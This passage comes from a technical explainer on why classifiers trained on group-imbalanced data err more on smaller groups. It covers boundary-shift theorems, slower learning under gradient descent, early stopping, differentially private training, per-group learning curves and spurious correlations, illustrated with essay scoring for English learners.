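- Near the boundary on its negative side, raising B's share would raise the log-odds at a rate of at least $c'$. Near the boundary on its positive side, it must not lower them.
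- In the region on the negative side, B makes up a larger fraction of the positives than it does overall, by at least $\kappa$.
- That region has positives in it, with a density of at least $c_\Psi$.
- Even the classifier trained on equal shares finds at least as large a share of A's positives as of B's.

The first condition means that skewing the data moves the boundary and shrinks the region where the classifier predicts a positive label. The second means that the positives this region loses come disproportionately from B. The third guarantees that it loses some positives, and the fourth ensures that B's extra losses widen the error gap instead of closing one that favoured B.

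In the worked example, the lost region at 90/10 runs from −0.5 to −0.08. It contains 16% of the good answers by English learners and 7% of those by other pupils, so the true-positive gap rises by 9 points. The example meets all four conditions, and with its numbers the theorem guarantees a rise of at least about 4 points, roughly half the actual rise.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the gap that grows linearly with $s_A - \tfrac12$, as long as the three constants stay bounded away from zero. The gap itself need not grow linearly, and in the example it rises quickly at first and then levels off.

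The conditions must also hold over a wider region than "near the boundary" suggests. On the negative side of the boundary, the region runs from a probability of one half down to B's share of the data. With a 90/10 split, it covers every example with between a 10% and a 50% chance of being positive, and with a 99/1 split it reaches down to 1%. A developer could not easily check the conditions over such a wide range for a real text classifier, particularly with few examples from B. The theorem is best read as a proof that group size alone can widen the gap, even when the distribution of features and labels within each group stays the same, rather than as a way to predict by how much.

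Ma and colleagues also tested the effect in simulations with 15 features and logistic regression. They kept the training set at 6,000 examples, with half of each group positive, and cut B's share from 3,000 examples to 60. The true-positive gap generally rose as B shrank, while performance on a test set with equal numbers from every cell stayed comparatively stable. The worked example is roughly similar, with accuracy on an equal mix falling by less than two points between 50/50 and 90/10. A developer using such a test set would therefore see little sign of the gap unless they broke the results down by group.

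### The theorem on scarce positives

Groups of equal size can still differ in prevalence, the share of their examples that are positive. The second theorem covers a group B with a lower prevalence than A, and compares the skewed data with data that has extra positives from B, enough to bring B up to A's prevalence. Adding them raises the log-odds at $x$ by exactly

$$\log\big(1 + (\mathrm{OR}-1)\,\omega_B(x)\big)$$

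Here $\omega_B(x)$ is B's share of the positives with features $x$ before the addition. OR is the odds ratio between the groups, A's ratio of positives to negatives divided by B's.

The earlier table of training answers shows how large this can be. Its odds ratio is 9 (450/450 divided by 10/90), and matching the prevalences would take 80 more high-scoring answers from English learners. Suppose English learners wrote half of the high-scoring answers of a certain kind, and the scorer gives such an answer a 27% chance of deserving a high mark. The additional answers would raise its log-odds by $\log 5$, or 1.6, and its probability to 65%, so the mark would change from low to high. The probabilities for kinds of answer that only other pupils write would stay the same.

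Given conditions like those of the first theorem, Ma and colleagues prove that the true-positive gap on the original data is at least

$$\frac{\kappa\, c_\Psi}{\bar\omega_A\,\bar\omega_B}\,\log\big(1 + 4\, s_B\,(\pi_A - \pi_B)\big)$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two prevalences. The condition that carries the most weight is again that B's positives are over-represented on the negative side of the boundary. If good answers by English learners looked just like good answers by other pupils, $\omega_B(x)$ would be the same everywhere and $\kappa$ would be zero. Making them scarcer would still make the scorer stricter, but it would be equally strict with good answers from both groups.

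The gap can be misleading on its own, as the simulations on prevalence show. With 3,000 training examples per group, Ma and colleagues reduced B's positives from 1,500 to 30, replacing the rest with negatives. The gap rose at first, then fell when the imbalance became extreme, because the classifier had begun to miss positives in both groups.

The two kinds of imbalance can also pull in opposite directions. Low prevalence lowers $\eta_B$, which weakens or reverses the first theorem's effect of group size. In a dataset where English learners are both few and mostly low-scoring, adding a random sample of their answers may do little for those who write good ones, or even make things slightly worse. Adding high-scoring answers specifically is a different intervention, and it is the one that Wang and colleagues tried when they added 20 such answers per question. (Ma and colleagues' own remedy,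 generating synthetic examples for chosen cells, also treats the cells separately.)

### When both groups need the same boundary

Minimising average error moves the decision boundary toward the larger group only when the two groups have different best classifiers. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) points out that if the best classifier for A is also the best for B, a developer could learn it from A's data alone. B's share of the training set could then be 50%, 5% or zero without changing where the boundary should be.

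The best cutoff can be the same for both groups even when the groups differ. Suppose the means are still 1 and −1 for other pupils but are 0.5 and −0.5 for English learners. English learners' good and weak answers are then harder to tell apart, but the best cutoff is 0 for both groups and so for any mixture of them. The error rate is 15.9% for other pupils and 30.9% for English learners, whether the training data is split 50/50 or 99/1. This error gap is larger than any in the table above, and it does not depend on group share.

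In this case, the formula still gives a non-zero effect away from the boundary, since the probabilities $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ differ everywhere except at 0. Changing the mix of groups would change the classifier's confidence but not its predicted labels, because both groups' probabilities cross one half at the same point. So a difference between groups in the features, or even in how the features relate to the label, isn't enough to show that imbalance matters. The more likely label has to differ between the groups for some of the inputs they share.

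### When the classifier can fit a different rule to each group

The other solution is a model that can treat the groups differently. Ma and colleagues assume that the classifier applies the same rule to everyone because its only input is $x$. In the worked example, suppose the scorer also received a feature equal to 1 for English learners and 0 for other pupils. A linear model with a weight of 2 on each feature would reproduce the log-odds of $2x$ and $2x + 2$ exactly. The cutoff on $x$ would in effect be −1 for English learners and 0 for other pupils, with a 15.9% error rate in both groups. Those weights would minimise each group's loss separately, so the groups' shares would no longer matter.

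The model can fit each group separately without an explicit group label, as long as the input reveals the group. If no combination of features occurs in both groups, the product $g_A(x)\,g_B(x)$ is zero everywhere, and group share has no effect. Text often contains clues to a writer's dialect or first language, but rarely enough to identify it with certainty. Where the groups overlap, the classifier has to make the same prediction for examples with the same features, even if the best prediction differs by group.

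Three qualifications keep this from being a general escape for large networks.

A linear classifier can fit every training example and still use a single boundary for both groups. In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021), Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues studied linear classifiers with enough features to label all the training data correctly. Each group had its own best boundary, and the smaller group supplied 5% of the examples. Among the classifiers they compared, the standard one, which keeps the same margin from the boundary for both groups, had the lowest overall error on new data and the largest gap in true-positive rate between the groups.

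Second, a separate rule for each group does not remove the effect of scarce positives. In the version of the worked example where only 10% of English learners' answers are good, a cutoff chosen for them alone would be about 0.1. With that cutoff, the scorer would still find only 46% of their good answers, compared with 84% for other pupils, even though its accuracy on English learners would be 93%. A model can lower its average loss by treating learner English as evidence for a low mark.

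Third, the argument applies to a classifier that has reached the lowest possible average loss with unlimited data. A network with the capacity for two rules may still learn the larger group's rule first, so that stopping early leaves it with a compromise. It may also have too few examples to learn the second rule at all. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues note that even when both groups follow the same learnable rule, a classifier trained on limited data may systematically fail to find it.

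### Why more data in the same proportions does not help

In the worked example, the best single cutoff is −0.08 whether the scorer is trained on 1,000 answers or a million. With a 90/10 split, English learners would write 100 of the 1,000 answers or 100,000 of the million, and 100,000 is ample. A scorer trained on 1,000 answers might set its cutoff somewhat above or below −0.08 by chance, while one trained on a million would set it almost exactly there, with an error rate of 24.8% for English learners.

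Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trained classifiers. With high probability, the true-positive gap is at least the bound from the theorem minus an allowance for error:

$$\Delta \;\geq\; C\left(s_A - \tfrac12\right) - R_n$$

One part of the allowance $R_n$ covers the model's inability to match the true probabilities, and the other covers the error from estimating its weights from $n$ examples. Only the second part depends on $n$. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. More data of the same kind therefore makes the guaranteed gap more certain but does not reduce it.

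The extra data can still help. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates each group's loss under the best shared predictor from the additional loss due to estimating that predictor from a finite sample. Because the groups share one predictor, data from either group can reduce the estimation loss for both. However, the same estimation error can increase one group's loss more than the other's if their features are distributed differently. As a small dataset grows, the smaller group's results may therefore improve and then level off while a gap remains.

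Developers can test whether the smaller group's errors come from competition over the decision boundary or from a lack of examples. The groups are probably competing over the boundary if doubling the training data in the same proportions leaves the smaller group's error rate unchanged, but changing the proportions at a fixed total size changes it. The smaller group mainly lacks examples if doubling the data lowers its error rate, but changing the proportions while keeping its number of examples fixed does not.

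## Why the smaller group is learned later in training

A network with enough capacity for two rules may learn them at very different speeds. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that would raise the average loss fastest, and then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this, usually on a small random batch of examples each time. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

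### How group share affects speed

The average loss is a weighted sum of the two groups' losses, so its gradient is a weighted sum too:

$$\nabla L = s_A \nabla L_A + s_B \nabla L_B$$

If both groups' average gradients have the same magnitude and the split is 90/10, the larger group (A) has nine times as much influence on the weight updates as the smaller one (B). The imbalance is more extreme for a single combination of group and label. In the science answers that Wang and colleagues used, high-scoring answers by English learners made up 3.76% of English learners' answers and less than 1% of all answers.

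A simple example shows what this does to the speed of learning when the groups do not compete at all. Suppose each group's predictions depend on a weight of its own, which starts at 0 and should end at 1, and the group's loss is half the squared distance still to go. If the steps are very small, the weight for group $g$ at time $t$ is:

$$w_g(t) = 1 - e^{-s_g t}$$

With a 90/10 split, training goes like this:

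| Time | A's weight | B's weight | Fall in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 99% |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 99.9% |

B's weight takes nine times as long as A's to reach 0.90. With equal shares, both would reach it at time 4.6. Training eventually fits both groups perfectly, so any gap comes from stopping too soon. But a developer watching the average loss would have little reason to continue after time 5, when B's weight is less than halfway to its final value.

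B does catch up, because A's gradient shrinks as the model fits A's examples. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from B.

### When early training makes the smaller group worse

If the groups share weights, the first steps can raise B's loss. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, call this "minority initial drop" and give the condition for avoiding it. Write $G_A$ and $G_B$ for the two weighted gradients in the sum above, and $\varphi$ for the angle between them. A small enough step lowers both losses, assuming A's pull is the stronger one, if:

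$$1 + \cos(\varphi)\,\frac{\lVert G_A\rVert}{\lVert G_B\rVert} > 0$$

When the two groups' average gradients are equally long and the groups have equal shares of the data, a small gradient step lowers B's loss unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With gradients of the same length but a 90/10 split, where B is the smaller group, the step raises B's loss once the angle between the gradients exceeds about 96 degrees. With a 99/1 split the limit is 90.6 degrees, so almost any conflict between the gradients raises B's loss.

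A spurious correlation can create that conflict. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model with a core feature, which always predicts the label, and a spurious one, which predicts it for a share $\alpha$ of the examples. If $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the two features, the margin, meaning how far the model leans toward the correct label, initially changes at these rates:

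$$\text{majority: } \frac{\beta_c + \beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{\beta_c - \beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2}$$

The majority's margin always rises, but the minority's falls if $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$ is larger than $\beta_c$. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9. By this formula, the minority's margin would fall if the background were more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird's own features. If they matched in 60% of the images, the background would need to be more than five times as strong.

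### The solution that ignores the smaller group

Bachoc and colleagues studied how close training comes to ignoring the minority. They split the loss into a majority part and a minority part. They call a solution for the majority part alone "stereotypical" and a solution for the whole loss "representative". They prove that when the minority part is small and changes slowly compared with the majority part, the solutions come in pairs, with each stereotypical one close to a representative one.

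Their bound is easiest to read for linear regression. Let $\hat\theta$, $\hat\theta_A$ and $\hat\theta_B$ be the best weights for all the data, for A alone and for B alone. The matrices $S_A$ and $S_B$ record how much each group's features vary in different directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ give the variation in the direction with the most and the least. Then:

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\hat\theta_A\rVert \;\leq\; \frac{2\,\lambda_{\max}(n_B S_B)}{\lambda_{\min}(n_A S_A)}\,\big(1+\lVert\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B\rVert\big)$$

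The bound is small when B has few examples or when its features vary little compared with A's. For example, suppose there is one feature, it varies equally in both groups, and A makes up 95% of the data. If the best weight is 1 for A and 0 for B, the best weight for all the data is 0.95. This is 0.05 from A's best weight, within the bound of 0.21.

The bound requires A's data to determine every weight. In the two-weight example above, they don't, because A's loss doesn't depend on B's weight. Large networks often have more weights than their data can determine, although adding a small penalty on the size of the weights restores the condition. Also, a short distance between two sets of weights doesn't guarantee that their predictions are similar.

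Bachoc and colleagues also describe a "majority-training zone", the set of weights from which a small step that lowers the full loss also lowers the majority's loss. They prove that any weights outside this zone lie in small regions around points where the majority's gradient is zero, including the stereotypical solutions, so training on everyone lowers the majority's loss over nearly all of the weight space. Training on everyone isn't guaranteed to lower the minority's loss. In linear regression, the region where it raises that loss can be large if the groups' best weights are far apart. The region can also be empty, for instance when the minority's loss is a scaled-down copy of the majority's, because every step that lowers one then lowers the other.

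What this means for training time is clearest on what they call an "unlucky" path, which reaches the stereotypical solution before moving on to the representative one. In linear regression, covering all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining distance takes at least

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(S)}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $S$ is the matrix for the pooled data. This proves that correcting the stereotypical solution takes extra time. It does not prove that a smaller minority makes the correction take longer, because B's share affects the bound only through $S$. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

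In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet18, an image network with 11 million weights, to tell cars from trucks after removing about 97% of the cars. They first trained it on the trucks alone, then on the trucks and the remaining cars. The second stage took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, yet changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size. The example is extreme, because a network that has seen only trucks can minimise its loss by calling everything a truck.

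### Measuring the delay

To measure the delay in ordinary training, Bachoc and colleagues defined the "fairness overcost". It compares the number of epochs until overall accuracy reaches a threshold, $T_{\text{overall}}$, with the number until the minority's accuracy does:

$$\text{overcost} = \frac{T_{\text{minority}} - T_{\text{overall}}}{T_{\text{overall}}}$$

If overall accuracy reaches 90% at epoch 50 and the minority's at epoch 196, the overcost is 292%.

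Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They removed most of the images from one class and treated what was left of it as the minority. The results at a 90% threshold, averaged over three runs, include these:

| Images left in the class | Share of all training images | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 292% | 145% |
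| 500 | 1.1% | 164% | 90% |
| 1,500 | 3.2% | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 8.2% | 0% | 0% |

When only 50 images were left in the class, ResNet18's accuracy on them stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. ResNet101, with 42 million weights, roughly halved the overcost. The smallest network, with 543,000 weights, had an overcost of 450%.

In the last row, the reduced class had 8.2% of the images and showed no delay, although the other classes together had 91.8%. There were nine of those classes, each with 10.2% of the images, so the reduced class was hardly rarer than any one of them. These experiments therefore measure class imbalance more than group imbalance.

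The minorities in the other two datasets are closer to groups in the sense used here. On Adult, a collection of US census records, the task was to predict whether a person had a high income. The minority was high-income women, about 3% of the training data, and the overcost was 416%. Everyone in this minority has the same correct label, so it is a cell, like high-scoring English learners. A model that predicts low incomes for all women gets every member wrong. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the task was to tell highways from rivers. The minority was the roughly 3% of images with a bluish tint, and the overcost was 45%. This minority is the closest to a group defined independently of the label, although rivers may be over-represented among bluish images.

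All these figures measure accuracy on the training examples, and a network can memorise 50 photographs without becoming good at recognising new ones. Bachoc and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so the figures may not apply to a fine-tuned language model, which starts with useful features.

### When the smaller group comes first

A group's share of the data does not always determine whether a model learns it first. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) derives equations for each group's loss throughout training, and these equations become exact as the number of features grows. It uses the same kind of model as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, with a linear rule for each group and one linear classifier for both, and the classifier trains on each example once.

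If the groups' features have the same average and their rules are similar, the group whose features vary more improves faster at first, whatever its share of the data. Early steps move the classifier toward both rules, and the same change in the weights has a larger effect on examples with larger feature values. Later, the classifier can't fit both rules where they differ. With a small learning rate, it ends up closer to the rule of the group with the larger product of data share and feature standard deviation.

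Suppose A supplies 80% of the examples and B 20%, but B's features have a standard deviation of 2 and A's have a standard deviation of 1. If the two groups' rules are nearly identical, B's loss initially falls about twice as fast. Later in training, the relevant quantity is each group's share of the examples times its standard deviation. This is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for B, so A eventually overtakes B.

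Training can also have an earlier phase if the groups' average features differ and one label is more common within a group. The classifier can then use the difference in averages as a shortcut to the label. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, with groups of equal size and variance, that shortcut classified 90% of examples correctly, and by their formulas the classifier learned it about 160 times as fast as the real rule. In another, where A had 75% of the data but less varied features, the advantage went first to A, then to B and finally back to A.

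The same reversal occurred in a small neural network trained to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group made up only 10% of the images, but its pixel values were five times as large. Early in training, the network did better on that group than on the rest of the images, but later it did worse. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, changing the groups' shares of the data barely affected the learning curves until late in training.

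These results are compatible with the long delays that Bachoc and colleagues found. When Jain and colleagues saw reversals without a shortcut, the labels were balanced and the groups' rules were related, so the early training steps helped both groups. A rare class, or a cell whose members all have a label that is uncommon in their group, conflicts with the rest of the data from the start. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will learn a small group late, but has more reason to expect it for high-scoring English learners than for English learners as a whole.

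### Stopping when validation accuracy peaks

Developers often check accuracy after each epoch on a validation set, which they keep out of training, and stop training when accuracy no longer improves. This practice, called early stopping, saves time and can prevent overfitting, but overall validation accuracy can level off while accuracy for a smaller group is still improving.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) observed that BERT learned minority examples later in training. They fine-tuned it on 393,000 pairs of sentences to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The answer is usually yes when most of the second sentence's words also appear in the first, but this correlation is spurious. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager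 saw the tourists", even though it contains all of the same words. The minority examples were pairs with at least 80% overlap and no implication.

Average validation accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5, but accuracy on the minority examples rose until around epoch 10. The loss on minority training examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Stopping after two epochs without improvement in that average accuracy would have ended training at about epoch 7. The three-epoch limit that Devlin and colleagues used for BERT's standard language tasks would have ended it even earlier.

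Tu and colleagues also tested the model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that word overlap is misleading. An earlier study had reported 53.8% accuracy for BERT on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 20 epochs and reached 62.5%, while accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 84.0% to 84.5%. The minority here is a type of sentence pair rather than a group of people, but the result is direct evidence that a fine-tuned language model can keep learning minority examples after its average accuracy has levelled off.

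Deciding when to stop training based on validation loss could be worse. In the BERT experiment, average validation loss rose while accuracy barely changed. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model was becoming less confident without changing its predicted labels. A developer who stopped when the loss began to rise would have missed the later gains on minority examples.

Overall accuracy hides these gains because the smaller group makes up so little of the validation set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 science answers, 50 of them by English learners, and five more epochs let the scorer mark six more of those 50 correctly. Its accuracy on English learners' answers rises by 12 percentage points. If it also makes six new errors on the other 950 answers, its accuracy on those falls by about 0.6 points and overall accuracy stays the same.

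Running more epochs and choosing the one with the best overall accuracy only partly solves the problem. Tu and colleagues chose their models this way, and the longer run still helped. But when overall accuracy is nearly flat from epoch 5 to epoch 20, chance differences determine which epoch is chosen. Tu and colleagues conclude that ordinary validation data is not enough for choosing when to stop. Tracking each group's accuracy separately is more informative if the validation set has enough members of each group. Under reweighting, however, worst-group accuracy can fall with further training.

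### How private training can worsen the delay

Developers who fine-tune on hospital notes or other sensitive records may use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, modifies gradient descent by clipping each example's gradient, which shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$, and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, measures how much the model may reveal, and smaller values give stronger protection.

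Clipping makes it harder for a smaller group to catch up. Examples that the model handles badly tend to have long gradients, which partly make up for the group's small size. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured this on handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Without clipping or noise, the average gradient early in training had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the other digits. Their private training clipped each example's gradient to a length of at most 1, which removed most of that advantage.

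After 60 epochs, ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the 8s and 99% on the 2s, which were not scarce. Private training reached 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s. Clipping without noise reached 93% on the 8s, so most of the drop in accuracy on the 8s appeared only with clipping and noise together.

Noise interferes more with learning from a smaller group because the group contributes a weaker signal. A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, but the noise was as large as it would have been with 25. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) derives an upper limit on each group's loss when a simple image network is trained privately. In that formula, halving a group's share of the data halves the rate at which its initial loss fades and doubles the error due to noise. Clipping removes more of the signal from groups with longer gradients, which slows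 their learning further.

More training helps less here because every step uses up some of the privacy budget. For a fixed budget, the standard deviation of the noise must grow with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long doubles the noise. Tian and colleagues point out that the budget can run out during the minority initial drop. Clipping can also prolong the drop, because A's clipped gradients don't start to shrink until their unclipped size falls below the limit.

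Pre-training can help by reducing the number of private steps the model needs, but the benefit depends on how similar the pre-training and private datasets are. Xu and Chen pre-trained a ResNet18 on upright CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy was 91% with no rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees.

When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned a pre-trained image network to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, private training also reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. They found the same pattern when classifying the sentiment of tweets, with 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make that task easier, however, they had added to 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect.

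Private training does not always widen the accuracy gap between groups. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) compared private and ordinary training on six datasets. Private training lowered overall accuracy on all six but significantly widened the gap on only four. One of the two exceptions was an employment dataset in which they compared people with and without vision difficulty, chosen because the group sizes were so unequal. Choosing the training settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the harm from private training on only one. They also cite earlier evidence that private training can hurt an over-represented group if its gradients are longer, so group size alone does not determine which group is harmed.

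A gentler form of clipping may help. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) changes the length of a gradient $g$ to $\lVert g\rVert\tanh(C/\lVert g\rVert)$, which approaches the limit $C$ gradually. In tests that included a BERT model fine-tuned on hospital notes, this reduced disparities between subgroups by up to 87% compared with standard DP-SGD. However, gradients far above the limit still end up with nearly the same length. For example, with a limit of 1, lengths of 3 and 12 become 0.96 and 1.00.

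Noise also does not explain every gap. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) compared the toxicity of text that DistilGPT2, a small text generator, produced from prompts about men and about women. The difference was 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.052 after differentially private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 3$. It was larger still, at 0.087, with $\varepsilon = 20$, a looser privacy guarantee that requires less noise. The researchers attribute the widening to gradients that converge at different speeds for different groups.

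Very strong noise can narrow a gap by making the model inaccurate for every group. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), private training pushed accuracy below 5% for some subgroups, while fairness measures sometimes improved because accuracy had fallen for all groups.

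## What goes wrong when a group has few examples

Even a model that trains long enough may do badly on a group because it has too few of that group's examples to learn from. The number of examples matters more here than the group's share of the training data. The share sets the group's weight in the average loss, but the number limits how precisely training can estimate what is particular to the group. Fifty answers by English learners make up 5% of a training set of 1,000 and 50% of a set of 100, but they contain the same information about how English learners write.

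### Learning curves for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use a formula with both counts in it. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples out of a total of $n$, its expected loss is approximately:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{q_g}} + \delta_g$$

The first term falls as the number of examples from the group grows, and the second falls as the total number of examples grows, whichever group they come from. The constant $\delta_g$ is the loss that remains with unlimited data.

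A simple linear model shows why there are two terms. It gives both groups the same weights on every feature, but each group has its own baseline. Examples from either group help estimate the weights, but only a group's own examples help estimate its baseline. Uncertainty about the baseline adds $1/n_g$ times the noise variance to the group's squared error, which is 10% of that variance with 10 examples and 0.1% with 1,000. Giving a model a group label, which closed the gap in the earlier cutoff example, can therefore increase the error for a group with very few examples. Rolf and colleagues found that losses for groups with a small share of the training data could rise more steeply when the features included group membership.

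They fitted the formula to five datasets by training on many subsets of different sizes and mixes. In one, an image network had to tell things that move by air (birds and planes) from things that move on land (horses and cars), and the groups were animals and vehicles. For animals, the fit gave $\sigma = 1.9$, $p = 0.47$ and $\delta = 0.0011$, with $\tau$ close to zero. For vehicles, it gave 1.6, 0.54 and 0.0014, again with $\tau$ close to zero. These values imply the following error rates:

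| Animals | Vehicles | Animals' share | Error on animals | Error on vehicles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 19.6% | 2.0% | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 14.2% | 2.0% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 8 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 4 points |

The second and third rows have the same number of animals, so the error on animals is the same, even though animals make up 10% of the data in one and 50% in the other. Discarding 8,000 vehicles narrows the gap only by making the network worse on vehicles. Because the exponent is 0.47, it takes about 4.4 times as many animals to halve the part of the error on animals that more data can remove.

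Diminishing returns also mean that sampling groups in proportion to the population isn't the best way to maximise overall accuracy. If $\gamma_g$ is a group's share of the population and both groups have the same exponent $p$, the share of the training data that minimises the average loss is:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_{h}(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with $p = 0.5$ and equal values of $\sigma$, this comes to about 19%. The first few hundred examples from a small group lower its loss so much that they are worth collecting even for a developer who cares only about average loss.

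Results differed on other datasets. One task was to predict which students on online courses would earn a certificate, with students grouped by education. For the less educated group, the fitted values were $\sigma = 0.08$, $p = 0.14$, $\tau = 0.73$ and $q = 0.63$. If a training set of 1,000 included 50 of these students, raising their number to 500 without changing the total would lower the fitted loss by 0.001. Doubling the total without adding any less educated students would lower it by 0.0024. Alloula and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that an under-represented group always gains from more of its own data.

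The formula is better at describing past results than at planning data collection. Rolf and colleagues note that quite different parameters can fit the same results. In one test, they fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews from two genres, then used it to choose the mix of genres for a new training set of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

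### Bias, variance and noise

A gap can also come from causes that no number of examples will remove. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these causes by imagining many classifiers, each trained on a different random sample of the same size. Take one kind of answer by an English learner, for which the best possible prediction is a high mark:

- Noise is the error that even the best prediction makes. If human raters give a low mark to 10% of such answers, the noise is 0.1.
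- Bias is 1 if most of the classifiers give the wrong mark, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance is the share of classifiers that disagree with the majority of them. If 70 out of 100 give a high mark, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.3.

Averaging over a group's examples gives its noise $N$, bias $B$ and variance $V$. For two groups, the gap in expected error is:

$$\left|(N_A - N_B) + (B_A - B_B) + (V_A - V_B)\right|$$

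(The averages need some changes of sign. Where most classifiers are wrong, for example, the ones that disagree with them are right, so variance lowers the error.)

Variance is the source of error most likely to affect a small group, because a different handful of its examples could have produced a noticeably different classifier. More examples from that group reduce variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, or features that let the model treat the groups differently. In the earlier cutoff example with a 90/10 split, the shared cutoff added 8.9 points of error for English learners. That added error is bias, so more answers in the same proportions did not remove it. Noise falls only if the developer measures something new about each case. If noise differs between groups, Chen and colleagues prove that no classifier using the same information can equalise the groups' expected errors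 without adding bias or variance.

They tested this on the Adult census dataset, counting incomes above $50,000 as high. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it did not use gender as a feature. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the difference in false-negative rates between men and women by 40%. On the full data, that difference was 6 points (44.8% for women, 38.8% for men), and the fitted curves implied that it would still be about 4 points with unlimited data. The difference in false-positive rates was 8 points and would stay there. One estimate put the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men were harder to predict even though the dataset had more of them.

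Among managers and executives, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, a wider gap than in all other occupations, where it missed 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, adding variables that describe managerial jobs in more detail could narrow the gap.

A group with few examples does not always have a large error. When a model predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the data but had the lowest loss of five ethnic groups, lower than white patients, who made up 70.8%. In another task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate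 this gap.

### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

A network with enough weights to fit any training example could, in principle, fit a small group perfectly, but that may not help when the data contain spurious correlations. In the Waterbirds dataset, a rule that uses only the background, calling every bird over water a waterbird and every other bird a landbird, mislabels 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5%. Training can therefore reach a low average loss without relying on the bird's own features, even though one rule based on those features would work for all four combinations of bird type and background.

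Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, measured how much a fine-tuned network relies on the background. He fine-tuned a small pre-trained image network on Waterbirds with the ordinary average loss, then cut out waterbirds that had appeared over water and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network classified 93.2% of them correctly on another water background and 40.6% on a land background, averaged over five training runs. The birds and labels were the same in both tests, so the 52.6-point drop comes from the background.

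Ordinary validation does little to discourage such a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that relying on the feature can improve results on new data with the same correlation. A developer who picks the model with the best average validation score may therefore pick one that uses the shortcut.

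In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a model is large enough to label every training example correctly. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the smallest group. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images. As they widened the network, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose above 60%. On the Waterbirds dataset, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features that still made training errors. Among models with no training errors, the lowest was 42.4%.

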